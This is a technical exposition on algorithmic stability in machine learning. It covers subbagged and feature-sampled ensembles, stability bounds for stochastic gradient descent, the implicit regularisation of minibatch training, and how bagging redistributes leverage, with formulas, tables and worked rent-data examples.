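Soloff and colleagues compared three kinds of learner with subbagged versions of themselves. Each subbagged version had 10,000 members, each trained on half of the data. The main experiment used logistic regression with a very weak penalty, on 500 points and 200 features. Under the theorem, at most about 5% of the points can move such an ensemble's predicted probability by more than 0.1. The ensemble stayed within the guarantee, while the single model was far outside it.

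With 1,000 points, the single model was quite stable. Each member of the ensemble trained on only 500 points, a number at which the single model had been very unstable, yet the ensemble was about as stable as the single model trained on 1,000. This is good evidence that the averaging produces the stability, because the individual members were unstable.

A small neural network slightly exceeded the theoretical limit by itself, and subbagging made it more stable. Deep regression trees were highly unstable, but their ensemble again satisfied the guarantee. Each comparison used one simulated data set and one test point. The experiments measured only stability, so they do not show how much accuracy the members lose by training on half of the data.

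### What the bound implies for error on new data

Average stability at a fixed test point does not control the generalisation gap, as the example of the memorising learner showed. It does control a related difference. The leave-one-out error is the average error on each training point of a model trained without that point. For losses between 0 and 1 and independent data, Elisseeff and colleagues proved that, with 95% probability, the error on new data exceeds the leave-one-out error by at most

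√((2 + 12nβ)/(0.05n)),

where β is the expected change in loss when one point is removed.

Combining the two results guarantees little at ordinary sample sizes. If predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the loss is the absolute error, and p = 0.5, then the stability theorem implies that β is at most 1/(2√(n − 1)). With 1,000 points, the limit on the excess error is then about 2, although the loss can never exceed 1. With a million points, the limit is 0.35. The combined result does explain why a stable ensemble's leave-one-out error becomes trustworthy as the data grow.

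### Unbounded predictions and other outputs

Many regression methods can predict any number. The proof uses M only to limit the variance of the members' predictions, so Soloff and colleagues also state the theorem with that variance in place of M. If a few members' extreme predictions make the variance too large, one can clip every member's prediction to the range of responses in the training data. Deleting a point changes this range only if the point has the largest or smallest response, so clipping adds at most 2/n to δ. Clipping to a narrower range that ignores a few extreme responses also works, but adds slightly more to δ.

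In *Stability via resampling*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) proved the same bound for learners that output a vector (such as a set of coefficients) or a function (such as a fitted curve) rather than a single number. M becomes the radius of the set of possible outputs. If the radius stays the same and the distance is Euclidean or similar, the bound does not get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

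They illustrate the need for this with a study that used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate how West Germany's economy would have developed without reunification. Denmark had a weight of zero and the United States 22%, but if Denmark is removed and the weights are recalculated, the United States' weight falls to zero. Interpreting the weights requires all of them to be stable, which a guarantee for a single prediction does not ensure.

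With other distances, the bound grows with dimension. If the output is a set of probabilities for K candidate models, one natural distance between two outputs is the largest difference in the probability they give to any group of models. Converting the Euclidean bound to this distance gives a bound that grows in proportion to K. A separate theorem in *Stability via resampling* reduces the growth to log K.

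Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, go further and allow any change to the data and any way of averaging over randomly modified copies of it. For example, the change could corrupt several entries, and the copies could contain added noise instead of missing rows. For predictions between 0 and 1, they bound the mean squared change by a quantity that depends on the type of change and the averaging scheme but not on the learner. This quantity is small when copies of the original data and copies of the altered data look nearly alike, because no bounded learner can then give very different averages on the two. The bound is tight over all learners together, though a particular ensemble may be much more stable than the bound implies. They also found that it gives much stronger guarantees than earlier arguments based on data privacy, which also use noise to hide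 the difference between two data sets.

### The same bound for features

The proof works equally well for columns. Ma and Sun showed that if each member uses a uniformly chosen share q of the features, and the ensemble is again very large, then

feature instability ≤ M²/(d − 1) · q/(1 − q).

With 100 features and M = 1, the square root of the bound is 0.10 at q = 0.5 and 0.034 at q = 0.1. The bound does not depend on the number of training points, so collecting more data does not improve the guarantee. The guarantee is weak when there are few features. With the four features of the rent example and q = 0.5, the square root is 0.58M.

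Both bounds apply to minipatch ensembles if their predictions are bounded. The bounds hold even if the learner makes random choices of its own, which include the choice of columns when a row is deleted and the choice of rows when a column is deleted. Ma and Sun also proved bounds for methods that choose features again at every step, as random forests do, but these bounds weaken as the number of steps grows.

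### Exact instability in linear models

For least squares on random submatrices, Ma and Sun calculated the instability itself instead of a bound. They used the same linear model as LeJeune and colleagues, with independent normal features and n and d growing in proportion. As with the risk, the result splits into pairs of members. When each fit has more points than features, the instance instability is approximately

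(1/B) · 2γq(1 − p)(σ² + 1 − q)/((p − γq)(1 − γq)) + (1 − 1/B) · (1/n) · γq²(σ² + (1 − q)²)/(1 − γq²)².

The part with weight 1/B does not shrink as n grows. It arises because Ma and Sun draw new rows after deleting a point, so it is zero at p = 1, where there are no other rows to draw. The remaining part comes from pairs of different members and falls in proportion to 1/n.

A single fit is extremely unstable when it has almost as many features as points, because the difference p − γq in the denominator is then close to zero. Feature instability also peaks there. Ma and Sun saw both peaks in simulations with 400 points and between 100 and 900 features. Changing p or q moves the peaks, and averaging flattens them.

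The table below applies these formulas to the earlier worked example, which has 1,000 points, 500 features, γ = 0.5 and σ² = 1. The ensembles use p = 0.8 and q = 0.586, the best feature ratio for a very large ensemble.

| Model | Instance instability | Feature instability |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the full table | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| One member | 0.46 | 1.48 |
| 10 members | 0.046 | 0.149 |
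| 100 members | 0.0049 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 members | 0.0008 | 0.0029 |
| Very large ensemble | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |

Sampling without averaging makes the model far less stable. A single member is about 230 times as sensitive to a deleted row as least squares on the full table, and about 185 times as sensitive to a deleted column. The ensemble becomes more stable than the full fit only at about 225 members for deleted columns and 270 for deleted rows. In the limit of infinitely many members, it is almost seven times as stable as the full fit when a row is deleted and nearly six times as stable when a column is deleted.

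These large figures for small ensembles depend on drawing new subsamples, so they apply when someone deletes a row or column and retrains with a new seed.

In a very large ensemble, instance instability depends only on q when each fit has more points than features, and only on p when it has fewer. The same was true of the noise part of the risk. In the example, averaging fits on 29% of the rows and all the columns gives an instance instability of 0.293/n, the same as averaging fits on all the rows and 59% of the columns.

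Ridge regression with its best penalty has the same instance instability, at least to leading order. Under the assumptions of the model, the best ridge estimate is the expected value of the true coefficients given the data. The mean squared change from deleting a point therefore equals the increase in risk that the deletion causes, which the risk formula gives as 0.293/n. So in this model an ensemble reacts to a deleted point as strongly, on average, as its ridge counterpart does, which the equivalence theorems did not establish. The calculation assumes independent normal features, and it does not show that the two methods are equally sensitive to each individual point.

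When the table has many more rows than columns, part of the feature instability in a large ensemble is close to q²/d. This part depends on the number of features, so it does not vanish as more data arrive. For example, losing one of ten useful features removes information that extra rows cannot replace.

### How many members are enough

For bounded predictions, a simple calculation gives a rough answer. The average of B members has a variance of at most M²/B around the prediction of an infinite ensemble. If the two runs draw their samples independently, chance therefore adds at most 2M²/B to the instability. To keep this no larger than the bound in the stability theorem, one needs

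B = 2(n − 1)(1 − p)/p.

With 1,000 points, this comes to about 2,000 members at p = 0.5 and 18,000 at p = 0.1. Smaller samples give a better guarantee, but reaching it takes many more members.

Soloff and colleagues also concluded that B has to be of the same order as n, which they call typically unrealistic in practice. The explicit bound in *Stability via resampling* has 16e², or about 118, in place of the 2, which would mean about 118,000 members for 1,000 points at p = 0.5. The variance calculation suggests that most of this increase comes from slack in the proof.

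People who only need a fixed level of stability can often use far fewer members. If the members' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 200 members are enough to reduce the typical change due to chance to 0.01, whatever the size of the data set.

For feature stability, the number of members has to grow with d instead of n. Ma and Sun give the example of a table with 100,000 rows and 100 columns, which needs on the order of 100 members for feature stability and 100,000 for instance stability. These figures leave out constants. By the variance calculation, 100 features at q = 0.5 need about 200 members. Ma and Sun's bound holds with a chosen probability instead of on average, and at 95% it takes about 8,000 members to reduce the contribution of chance to the level of the infinite-ensemble bound. In their simulations, too, stability improves with B, and larger values of q need fewer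 members.

### Why the theorems do not cover a single network

The theorems can cover ensembles of neural networks, with each network's starting weights and batch order counted as the learner's own random choices. They do not cover a single network trained with minibatches or dropout.

The proof requires some members that the deleted point never affected. Minibatch training usually passes through the whole data set several times, so every point influences the weights. This makes p equal to 1 and the bound infinite. A run stopped halfway through its first pass would have p = 0.5, but the guarantee would apply to the average of many such runs. For a single run, B = 1, and the randomness of the draw can outweigh everything else.

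In a feature-sampled ensemble, averaging over the models that omit a feature is the same as retraining without it. Averaging over the dropout masks that hide an input is different, because the updates that hide it start from weights that the input has already influenced. The theorem applies even less directly to dropout on hidden units, which are not columns of the data, so deleting one does not correspond to deleting a feature.

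In the experiment by Warde-Farley and colleagues, the instance theorem therefore applies to the average of the 360 separate networks, after allowing for their finite number. It does not apply to the single dropout network that outperformed them.

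## The view that minibatch noise steers training towards solutions on which examples agree

Most neural networks come from a single run of minibatch training, which the ensemble theorems do not cover. Many researchers think that the random batches regularise such a run by themselves. Each example has a gradient, which describes how its loss changes with the weights. At weights where these gradients differ a lot, the updates depend heavily on which examples are in the batch. On this view, training tends to end up at weights where the gradients differ less.

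Two arguments support the view. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound on how far two training runs can drift apart when their data differ in one example. A later derivation shows that training implicitly penalises disagreement between gradients.

### How fast two runs drift apart

Hardt and colleagues compare two training runs that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order, but use data sets that differ in one example. On most steps, both runs draw an example that the data sets share. If the loss is convex (a single bowl with no separate valleys) and smooth, and the steps are not too large, such a step cannot move the two sets of weights further apart.

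The distance can grow only when the runs draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. This happens with probability 1/n at each step. Multiplying the expected distance by L turns it into a limit on the difference in loss:

uniform stability ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ αₜ

The same upper limit applies to the expected generalisation gap. For example, logistic regression on 10,000 points, scaled so that L = 1, might use a step size of 0.01 and one example per step. One pass over the data then takes 10,000 steps, and the step sizes add up to 100, so the limit is 0.02. After ten passes it is 0.2.

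This result doesn't require random selection. If each step averages the gradients of b examples, the changed example is in the batch with probability b/n but supplies only 1/b of the update, so the expected growth per step is still at most 2αL/n. In full-batch descent, where b = n, the example contributes to every step with a weight of 1/n, and the bound is the same. Hardt and colleagues also give this bound for full-batch descent, leaving out the constants. Short training with small steps keeps the bound small.

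Small batches save computation. In the logistic example, 10,000 full-batch steps have the same bound as one pass through the data one example at a time, but they need 100 million gradient calculations instead of 10,000.

### Non-convex losses

For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the proof does use the random order. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, L and the maximum curvature are both 1, and the step sizes are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For ten passes over 10,000 points, Hardt and colleagues' non-convex theorem gives a bound of about 0.09. Applying the same recursion to full-batch descent gives a bound of about 20, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

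The difference comes from when each method first uses the changed example. On a non-convex loss, a gap between two runs can widen at every later step, and it widens most while the step sizes are large. Full-batch descent uses the changed example from the start, while a run that takes examples in random order usually reaches it only after thousands of steps, when the step sizes have become tiny. Hardt and colleagues call this delay a burn-in period, and they could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch descent without convexity. But the theorem requires step sizes that shrink very quickly. In this example, they add up to only 12 over 100,000 steps.

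They also trained pairs of networks on image and language data, replacing one random example and keeping the seed fixed. The weights drifted apart more slowly than the theory allows, and the distance often rose with the generalisation gap. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap. In AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the weights diverged considerably more when the changed example came at the start of each pass than at the end. The experiments support the roles of step size and timing, but they did not include full-batch training, so they provide little evidence on whether random batches help. Hardt and colleagues left open the case of momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) has since addressed it.

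### Early stopping in least squares

If the loss includes a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² on the weights w, the convex bound levels off at 2L²/(μn), where L now covers the penalty's gradient too. The unpenalised bound reaches the same value when the step sizes add up to 1/μ. So stopping training when the step sizes add up to t may be much like using a penalty with μ = 1/t.

*The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) makes this precise for linear regression. It compares descent in very small steps, stopped at t, with ridge regression at the corresponding penalty, which is λ = n/t in the notation used here. In the rent example with size as the only feature, stopping at t = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 12. The stopped run has a coefficient of 1.37, compared with 1.08 for ridge and 2.17 for least squares. In general, the typical distance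 between the stopped and ridge coefficients is at most 30% of the length of the ridge vector, and the stopped run's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

Drawing minibatches with replacement does not strengthen this regularisation. The least-squares update is linear in the coefficients, so the average over all possible draws follows the full-batch path exactly. Individual runs scatter around that path, which can only increase the risk. The increase may be small. In a simulation with 100 points, 500 correlated features and batches of 20, Ali and colleagues found that minibatch descent had 1.0032 times the risk of ridge when each method balanced its bias and variance. Elsewhere on the path, the ratio reached 1.72.

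### The hidden penalty

People usually shuffle the data and go through it in batches, so each example appears once per pass. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) showed that this changes the average path of training.

A pass has m = n/b batches. Each step moves the weights, which changes the gradient that the next batch will have. To second order in the step size, these knock-on effects form a sum over pairs of batches, one earlier and one later. Averaging over all orders gives every pair of different batches the same weight. A continuous descent on the full loss would also contain pairs in which a batch responds to its own effect. Discrete steps lack these pairs, because training computes a batch's gradient before taking the step. Leaving them out has the same average effect as continuous descent on a modified loss,

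C(w) + (α/4) · (1/m) Σₖ ‖∇Cₖ(w)‖²,

where C is the full training loss and Cₖ the loss on batch k. Averaged over the ways of dividing the examples into batches, the penalty becomes

(α/4)‖∇C‖² + (α/4) · (n − b)/(n − 1) · Γ/b.

Here Γ is the mean squared distance between a single example's gradient and the average gradient, so it measures how much the examples disagree. Barrett and Dherin had shown in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) that full-batch descent also has the term (α/4)‖∇C‖², so only the term with Γ comes from sampling.

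This penalty differs from ridge, which always pulls the coefficient towards zero. In the rent example with size alone, and half the squared error as the loss, Γ is 2.39 at the least-squares coefficient of 2.17, falls to 1.00 at a coefficient of 1.33, and rises to 4.56 at zero. The penalty therefore pulls the coefficient towards 1.33, where the flats' gradients are most alike.

If a model can fit every training example perfectly, all the gradients are zero at such a fit, and so is the penalty. Smith and colleagues note that the original and modified losses then have the same global minima. The penalty can still influence which of these minima training reaches.

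### Batch size and step size

For a given Γ, the sampling term depends on b and α. The table shows its size for n = 50,000, relative to its value at b = 128.

| Batch size b | Same step size | Step size in proportion to b |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,048 | 0.060 | 0.96 |
| 25,000 | 0.0026 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

With equal step sizes, the term is about 17 times larger at b = 128 than at b = 2,048. Increasing the step size 16-fold along with the batch size keeps α/b constant and restores 96% of the term. The factor (n − b)/(n − 1) accounts for the remaining 4%, and it matters only when a batch contains a sizeable share of the data. At b = n, every batch is the full dataset, so batches cannot disagree and the term is zero at any step size.

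Smith and colleagues found that test accuracy also depended mainly on α/b, as long as the batches were not too large. The scaling stops working when the steps are long enough to make training unstable. It also multiplies the full-batch term (α/4)‖∇C‖² by 16, so the total penalty is not quite the same.

### Exact results for least squares

The modified loss is an approximation. For least squares, *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling for least squares* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) calculates the average path exactly, for any step size and any division into equal batches.

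In the rent example with size as the only feature, suppose that flats A, B and F form one batch and C, D and E the other, and that the step size is 0.1. The coefficient converges to 2.135, averaged over the two possible batch orders, instead of the least-squares value of 2.167. The modified loss is smallest at 2.141, so Smith and colleagues' approximation works well here. The hidden penalty moves the coefficient by only about 1.5%, whereas a ridge penalty of λ = 12 halves it.

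Lok and colleagues describe the effect of batching as a kind of shrinkage. They compare m minibatch steps of size α/m with one full-batch step of size α. Let s be the variance of the features along one of their main directions. With two batches and a very large number of points, the minibatch path is the one that full-batch descent would take if each s were replaced by

s(1 − αs/4).

The formula slows learning most in the directions with the largest variance, whereas ridge shrinks the directions with the smallest variance most.

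Most of this shrinkage comes from taking two short steps instead of one long one, not from random selection. When n is very large and d is fixed, all the batches have nearly the same covariance, so two minibatch steps have the same average effect as two full-batch steps of half the size. The formula for s then describes only the effect of splitting one long step in two. In the rent example, one full-batch step of 0.2 leaves 60% of the distance to the limit, two full-batch steps of 0.1 leave 64%, and a pass over the two shuffled batches leaves 63%. The difference between 64% and 63% is due to sampling, and it exists only because the sizes of the flats vary more in one batch than in the other.

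When minibatches are sampled with replacement, even this part disappears, and the average is 64% again. So in least squares, the disagreement penalty on the average path comes from sampling without replacement. When there are more features than points, shuffled minibatches and full-batch descent usually converge to the same limit on average, although they take different paths.

### Tests of the penalty in neural networks

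Smith and colleagues' derivation requires the step size multiplied by the number of batches per pass to be small, which they call "an extreme approximation". Their main experiment used batches of 32 from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and the best step size was 1/64. The product was therefore about 24, which is hard to call small unless the loss is very flat. The theory also describes only the average over batch orders, not the variation between individual runs.

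The experiments still fit the theory better than one might expect. Smith and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet image classifier for 6,400 passes through the training data at a constant step size. The step size that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy. They then used a small step size of 1/512 and added the penalty to the loss. Test accuracy rose, and the best coefficient for the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best step size without it. This agrees with the formula, in which the step size acts as the coefficient. But the penalty contained the full-batch term as well as Γ, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from agreement between examples.

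In another experiment, they took several shorter steps in a row on each batch. If the benefit came from the random scatter of the updates, this should have made little difference, because each batch would still move the weights by about the same total amount. The hidden penalty, however, should have weakened, because it depends on the length of each step. With 16 steps per batch, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. This is good evidence, at least for this network, that step length matters and not just the noise.

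### The bootstrap account

For a model with a single best fit, agreement between gradients is linked fairly directly to lower sensitivity to the data. Removing example i moves the weights by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, where gᵢ is the example's gradient at the solution and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the rent example, this estimate is 0.22 for flat A and 0.15 for flat C, and the actual changes are 0.33 and 0.17. The gradients average to zero at the solution, so Γ is their mean squared length there. For a given curvature, a smaller Γ therefore means that removing an example changes the weights less on average.

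The estimate fails for a network that fits every example perfectly. Its final gradients are all zero, but its weights may still depend heavily on individual examples because those examples affected earlier updates. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) therefore adds up the effects over the whole training run. The bootstrap is a statistical method that resamples the available data to estimate how much a result would vary with new data. Minibatches are also resamples of the training set, so the spread of their gradients can serve the same purpose.

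Lan and colleagues approximate the expected generalisation gap by half the mean squared change in the weights when one training example is replaced, counting changes more heavily in directions where the loss curves sharply. They bound this change by the sum of two terms. The population term measures how much gradients vary across all the data that could have been drawn. The sample term measures how far the gradients of the training examples are from the population average. As the training set grows, the spread of gradients within it converges to the spread in the population, so the hidden penalty on Γ should reduce the population term. Lan and colleagues say minibatch training does not control the sample term.

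The argument assumes that replacing one example changes the weights only slightly, so it cannot prove that training is stable. Its proof also unnecessarily drops a factor of 1/n, which makes the bound n times looser. Lan and colleagues extend the hidden penalty by analogy to batches drawn with replacement, although in least squares the average path with replacement shows no such penalty.

Their first experiment minimised functions of two variables. Each training set averaged 30 functions drawn with replacement from a pool of 30. All the functions in the pool shared one minimum, but many also had another elsewhere, so a training set could have a deep minimum that the full pool did not share. Minibatch descent had an average test loss of 5.3, compared with about 14 for full-batch descent and about 11 for full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise. In one case, minibatch descent reached the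 shared minimum even though the false one was deeper and wider. This suggests that noise helps more when it depends on the data, but the problem was artificial, and its false minima were exactly where the functions disagreed.

They then added explicit penalties for both terms to a simple non-convex regression model with 40 training examples and 100 features. Penalising both reduced the best test loss by 14% compared with penalising only the population term.

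Lan and colleagues added only the penalty for the sample term to a convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. Weak penalties consistently lowered the test loss compared with ordinary weight decay, but strong ones could raise it when the step size was large. Training took about 2.2 times as long. To save computation, they left the full-batch gradient out of the penalty, which reduced it to the squared length of the minibatch gradient. Smith and colleagues had derived this expression as the penalty hidden in minibatch training. The result is therefore evidence that strengthening the hidden penalty can help, but not that the sample term needs its own penalty.

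## The view that sampling only redistributes influence

Grandvalet (2004), in *Bagging Equalizes Influence*, argues that bagging evens out how strongly each training point affects the fit, and that changes in accuracy follow from this. Bagging should then help when the most influential points are misleading, as outliers often are, hurt when those points are unusually informative, and have no effect when all points already have the same influence. This argument concerns ensembles, and doubts about minibatch noise rest on different evidence.

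### Leverage

Grandvalet measures influence mainly by leverage, the weight of a point's own label in its fitted value. If the agent raised flat A's recorded rent by 1 and refitted the model, the predicted rent for A would rise by A's leverage. In least squares and ridge regression, the fitted values are Sy, where the matrix S depends only on the features. The leverage of point i is the diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ. The leverages add up to the degrees of freedom, which equal d for least squares with more points than features.

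With size as the only feature, flats A and F each have a leverage of 0.333 and the other four each have 0.083. Averaging the fits to all 20 sets of three flats lowers the leverage of A and F to 0.289 and raises that of the others to 0.106. The total remains 1 because every fit has one coefficient. A ridge penalty of λ = 12 instead halves every leverage, so the total falls to 0.5 but the proportions stay the same.

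Bagging has this effect mainly because it leaves points out. A bootstrap sample of n draws with replacement omits a given point about 37% of the time, and the point's label then has no weight. Grandvalet fitted a smooth curve to data with an isolated point whose leverage was 0.97. The point kept nearly all of its leverage whenever a sample included it, so bagging reduced its leverage to about 63% of its original value. Two outliers close together kept about 86% of their combined leverage, because only 14% of samples omitted both. Bagging is therefore less effective against clusters of influential points.

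Grandvalet also tested whether the repeated points in bootstrap samples matter. Counting each repeated point only once hardly changed the bagged curve. Giving the omitted points a small weight instead of none brought the curve close to the unbagged one.

### Bagging a median

Grandvalet's simplest experiment estimates the centre of a distribution from 20 numbers. A varying share of them comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and the rest from one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1. The bagged median is the average of the medians of 100 bootstrap samples. The table shows the variance of each estimate over 1,000 repetitions, which equals its expected squared error because all the estimates are unbiased.

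| Share from the wide distribution | Average | Median | Bagged median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| 20% | 1.062 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 70% | 3.565 | 1.121 | 1.544 |
| 100% | 5.020 | 6.933 | 6.143 |

The median of 20 numbers gives a weight of one half each to the 10th and 11th in order and no weight to the rest. Bagging spreads this weight over the neighbouring ranks, in the same way in every row of the table. At 20%, the neighbours usually come from the narrow distribution, so using them helps slightly, although the gain is not much larger than each figure's margin of error of ±0.005. At 70%, only the numbers in the very middle are likely to be reliable, and bagging raises the variance by 38%, far more than the margins of error.

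The usual explanation, that bagging reduces the variance of unstable estimates, does not fit these results well. The median varies most at 100%, where bagging helps, but it also varies much more at 70%, where bagging hurts, than at 20%. Bagging the average would change nothing, because every number already has the same weight.

### Why bagging worsens full least squares

Grandvalet then generated 250 data sets, each with 60 points and 30 correlated features, and averaged fits to 50 bootstrap samples of each data set. For least squares on all the features, the mean leverage is 30/60 = 0.5. Bagging left this mean unchanged and halved the standard deviation of the leverages, but the predictions got worse.

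The Gauss-Markov theorem explains why. Suppose the linear model is correct and the noise in different labels is uncorrelated and has the same variance. Ordinary least squares then has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the labels. The coefficients from bootstrap sample k are

(XᵀWₖX)⁻¹XᵀWₖy,

where the diagonal matrix Wₖ counts how often each point appears. Replacing y with its expected value Xβ gives β, so each fit is unbiased. The average of these fits is also an unbiased weighted sum of the labels, and the theorem implies that its variance cannot be lower than that of ordinary least squares.

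In the rent example, the size coefficient has a variance of 0.0833σ² under least squares and 0.0863σ² under the average over sets of three flats, an increase of 3.6%. But if the noise in the rents of A and F, the influential points, has twice the variance of the noise in the others, the average has about 8% less variance than least squares. The average has lower variance whenever the ratio of these noise variances exceeds about 1.2, so bagging can help even without gross outliers.

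Grandvalet checked this by giving every point an exact label and then disturbing one label at a time. Bagging helped a lot when the disturbed point had high leverage and hurt when it had low leverage. When the same disturbance was applied to every point in turn, bagging made least squares slightly worse overall.

The harm should shrink in larger tables and ensembles. Under the formula of LeJeune and colleagues, a very large ensemble that keeps all the features has the same risk as ordinary least squares, whatever the instance ratio. This agrees with Grandvalet's argument, because in a large table with normal features all the points have nearly the same leverage. Each bootstrap sample from Grandvalet's small table had only about 38 distinct points for 30 features, so the individual fits were erratic, and 50 of them were probably too few to average out the variation.

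Bagging did help when the model could use only one feature, which it chose from the data. The variance fell from 0.7 to 0.2 and the squared bias only from 1.5 to 1.4. Before bagging, about a tenth of the points largely determined which feature the model chose, and their average leverage was about 0.6. Many bootstrap samples omit any given point, so no single point can determine the choice in all of them. Bagging made this model more accurate but also slightly more complex, since the total leverage rose from 4.6 to 5.9.

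### When sampling also lowers total leverage

For least squares, sampling redistributes leverage without changing its total if every fit uses all the features and has more points than features. If a fit has fewer points than features, it reproduces the labels of its points exactly. Each point then has a leverage of 1 in the fits that include it and 0 in the others, so its average leverage is p. This average is the same for every point, and the total is pn.

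Sampling features also lowers the total leverage. If each fit has qd features and more than qd points, the leverages add up to qd. In the earlier example with γ = 0.5, the best ensembles used either 29.3% of the points or 58.6% of the features. Both have a total leverage of 0.293n, the same as the best ridge fit, compared with 0.5n for ordinary least squares. So the penalty view and Grandvalet's view are compatible. Mild sampling of rows evens out leverage, while sampling features, or keeping very few rows, also reduces the total as a penalty does.

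### Even influence can still mean less stability

Spreading leverage more evenly does not guarantee that a model changes less when someone deletes a point. In the rent example, averaging over sets of three flats made the leverages more even but the predictions slightly less stable.

*Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) reports the same kind of result with real data. Its classifiers predicted one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives, using 6,115 deaths for training and 1,726 from Dar es Salaam for testing. Each ensemble had 500 members, each trained on half of the data. The table shows how often deleting one training point changed the predicted cause, averaged over the test cases.

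| Classifier | Alone | Subbagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Subbagging greatly stabilised the unstable classifiers and slightly destabilised the stable ones. Edelhertz and colleagues found that it evened out influence even among stable classifiers that became less stable. They attribute the loss of stability to the limited number of ensemble members. To check this, they redrew the samples for naive Bayes without deleting any point, and the predictions changed almost as often as before. This is strong evidence that redrawing the samples caused the instability. It does not contradict the stability theorem, which assumes a very large ensemble.

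More members may not help much with the most ambiguous cases. When two causes are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch the prediction. For naive Bayes, the prediction for the least stable test case changed in 98.0% of comparisons with 500 members and in 98.5% with 2,500.

The effect of subbagging on instability also depends on how much the data changes. For a decision tree, subbagging raised instability from 0.2% to 1.3% when one point was missing, but lowered it from 31.7% to 12.5% when a bootstrap sample replaced the whole training set. Someone who expects to retrain on substantially different data may therefore accept a little extra noise.

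### Bias and variance as samples shrink

Smaller samples make the members more different from one another, but each member also has less to learn from. Buja and Stuetzle (2006), in *Observations on Bagging*, calculated this trade-off for U-statistics, which are averages of a function over single points, pairs or larger groups of points. Let g = 1/p − 1, so that g grows as the samples shrink. Leaving out terms that vanish faster than 1/n², subbagging changes the squared bias and the variance by

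(g² + 2g)V/n² and 2gU/n².

V is never negative, so the squared bias never falls and usually rises, but the variance may rise or fall because U can have either sign. If U = −4V, for example, subbagging lowers the expected squared error for any p above 1/7 and lowers it most at p = 1/4. If U is positive, subbagging doesn't lower the error at any sample size.

Subbagging the variance of normally distributed data, calculated by dividing by n, works best when each sample contains half of the points. Subbagging never helps with the square of the average of symmetric data. These effects are small in large samples, and Buja and Stuetzle say their theory does not explain the large improvements seen with decision trees.

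They also define bias unusually, as the difference between an estimate's expected value and the value the same method would give with unlimited data, which may itself be wrong. In a simulation, they fitted trees with only two leaves to data that followed a straight line. Smaller samples lowered the variance and brought the average prediction closer to the true line, because averaging smoothed out the single step in each tree. So their finding that bias rises does not mean that bagged predictions are further from the truth on average.

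Buja and Stuetzle also showed that sampling half of the points without replacement gives nearly the same results as ordinary bootstrap sampling. Grandvalet prefers sampling 63% of the points, because a bootstrap sample has a 63% chance of including a given point. In Grandvalet's regression experiment, 63% matched the bootstrap only slightly better than 50% did.

### Why not just use a penalty?

Even where sampling helps a linear model, an explicit penalty can do the same with less computation. In the earlier example, an average of ten fits, each on a random 58.6% of the features, has a higher risk than a single ridge fit with the best penalty. Each fit needs about a third of the arithmetic of a full fit, so the ten together need more than three times as much. Tuning λ adds little computation, because one decomposition of XᵀX can be reused for every value. If outliers are the problem, Grandvalet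 recommends standard robust methods for linear models, since bagging reduces the weight of an influential point but doesn't remove it.

The usual reply is that ensembles are easier to compute at scale. Their members don't interact, so many machines can train them in parallel, an advantage *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) also mentions. No machine needs to hold the whole table, which helps when the data are too large for one machine or when several organisations cannot pool their records.

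This reply is weaker than it seems for linear models with few features. XᵀX and Xᵀy are sums over rows, so organisations can share only their own totals, and the exact ridge solution can be computed from the combined totals. With 100 features, XᵀX has 10,000 entries however many rows there are, but with 100,000 features it has ten billion, which makes fitting small submatrices much more attractive. However, if each ensemble member uses one organisation's records, its data are not a uniform random sample, and the equivalence with ridge may not hold.

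The case for ensembles is stronger for non-linear models, which often have neither totals that can be added up nor a penalty known to have the same effect. Grandvalet also considers bagging appealing for these models because it works automatically, without a demanding search for the influential points.

### Bootstrapped neural ensembles

Neural networks are non-linear, but people who average several of them usually train every network on all the data. The networks differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and batch order. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* recommended this because bootstrap samples leave points out, and deep networks typically perform better with more data.

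Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether bootstrapping performs poorly because each resample leaves out some training points. Even after they adjusted for the share of distinct points, bootstrapped ensembles had no benefit over simpler baselines, so the loss of data cannot be the whole explanation.

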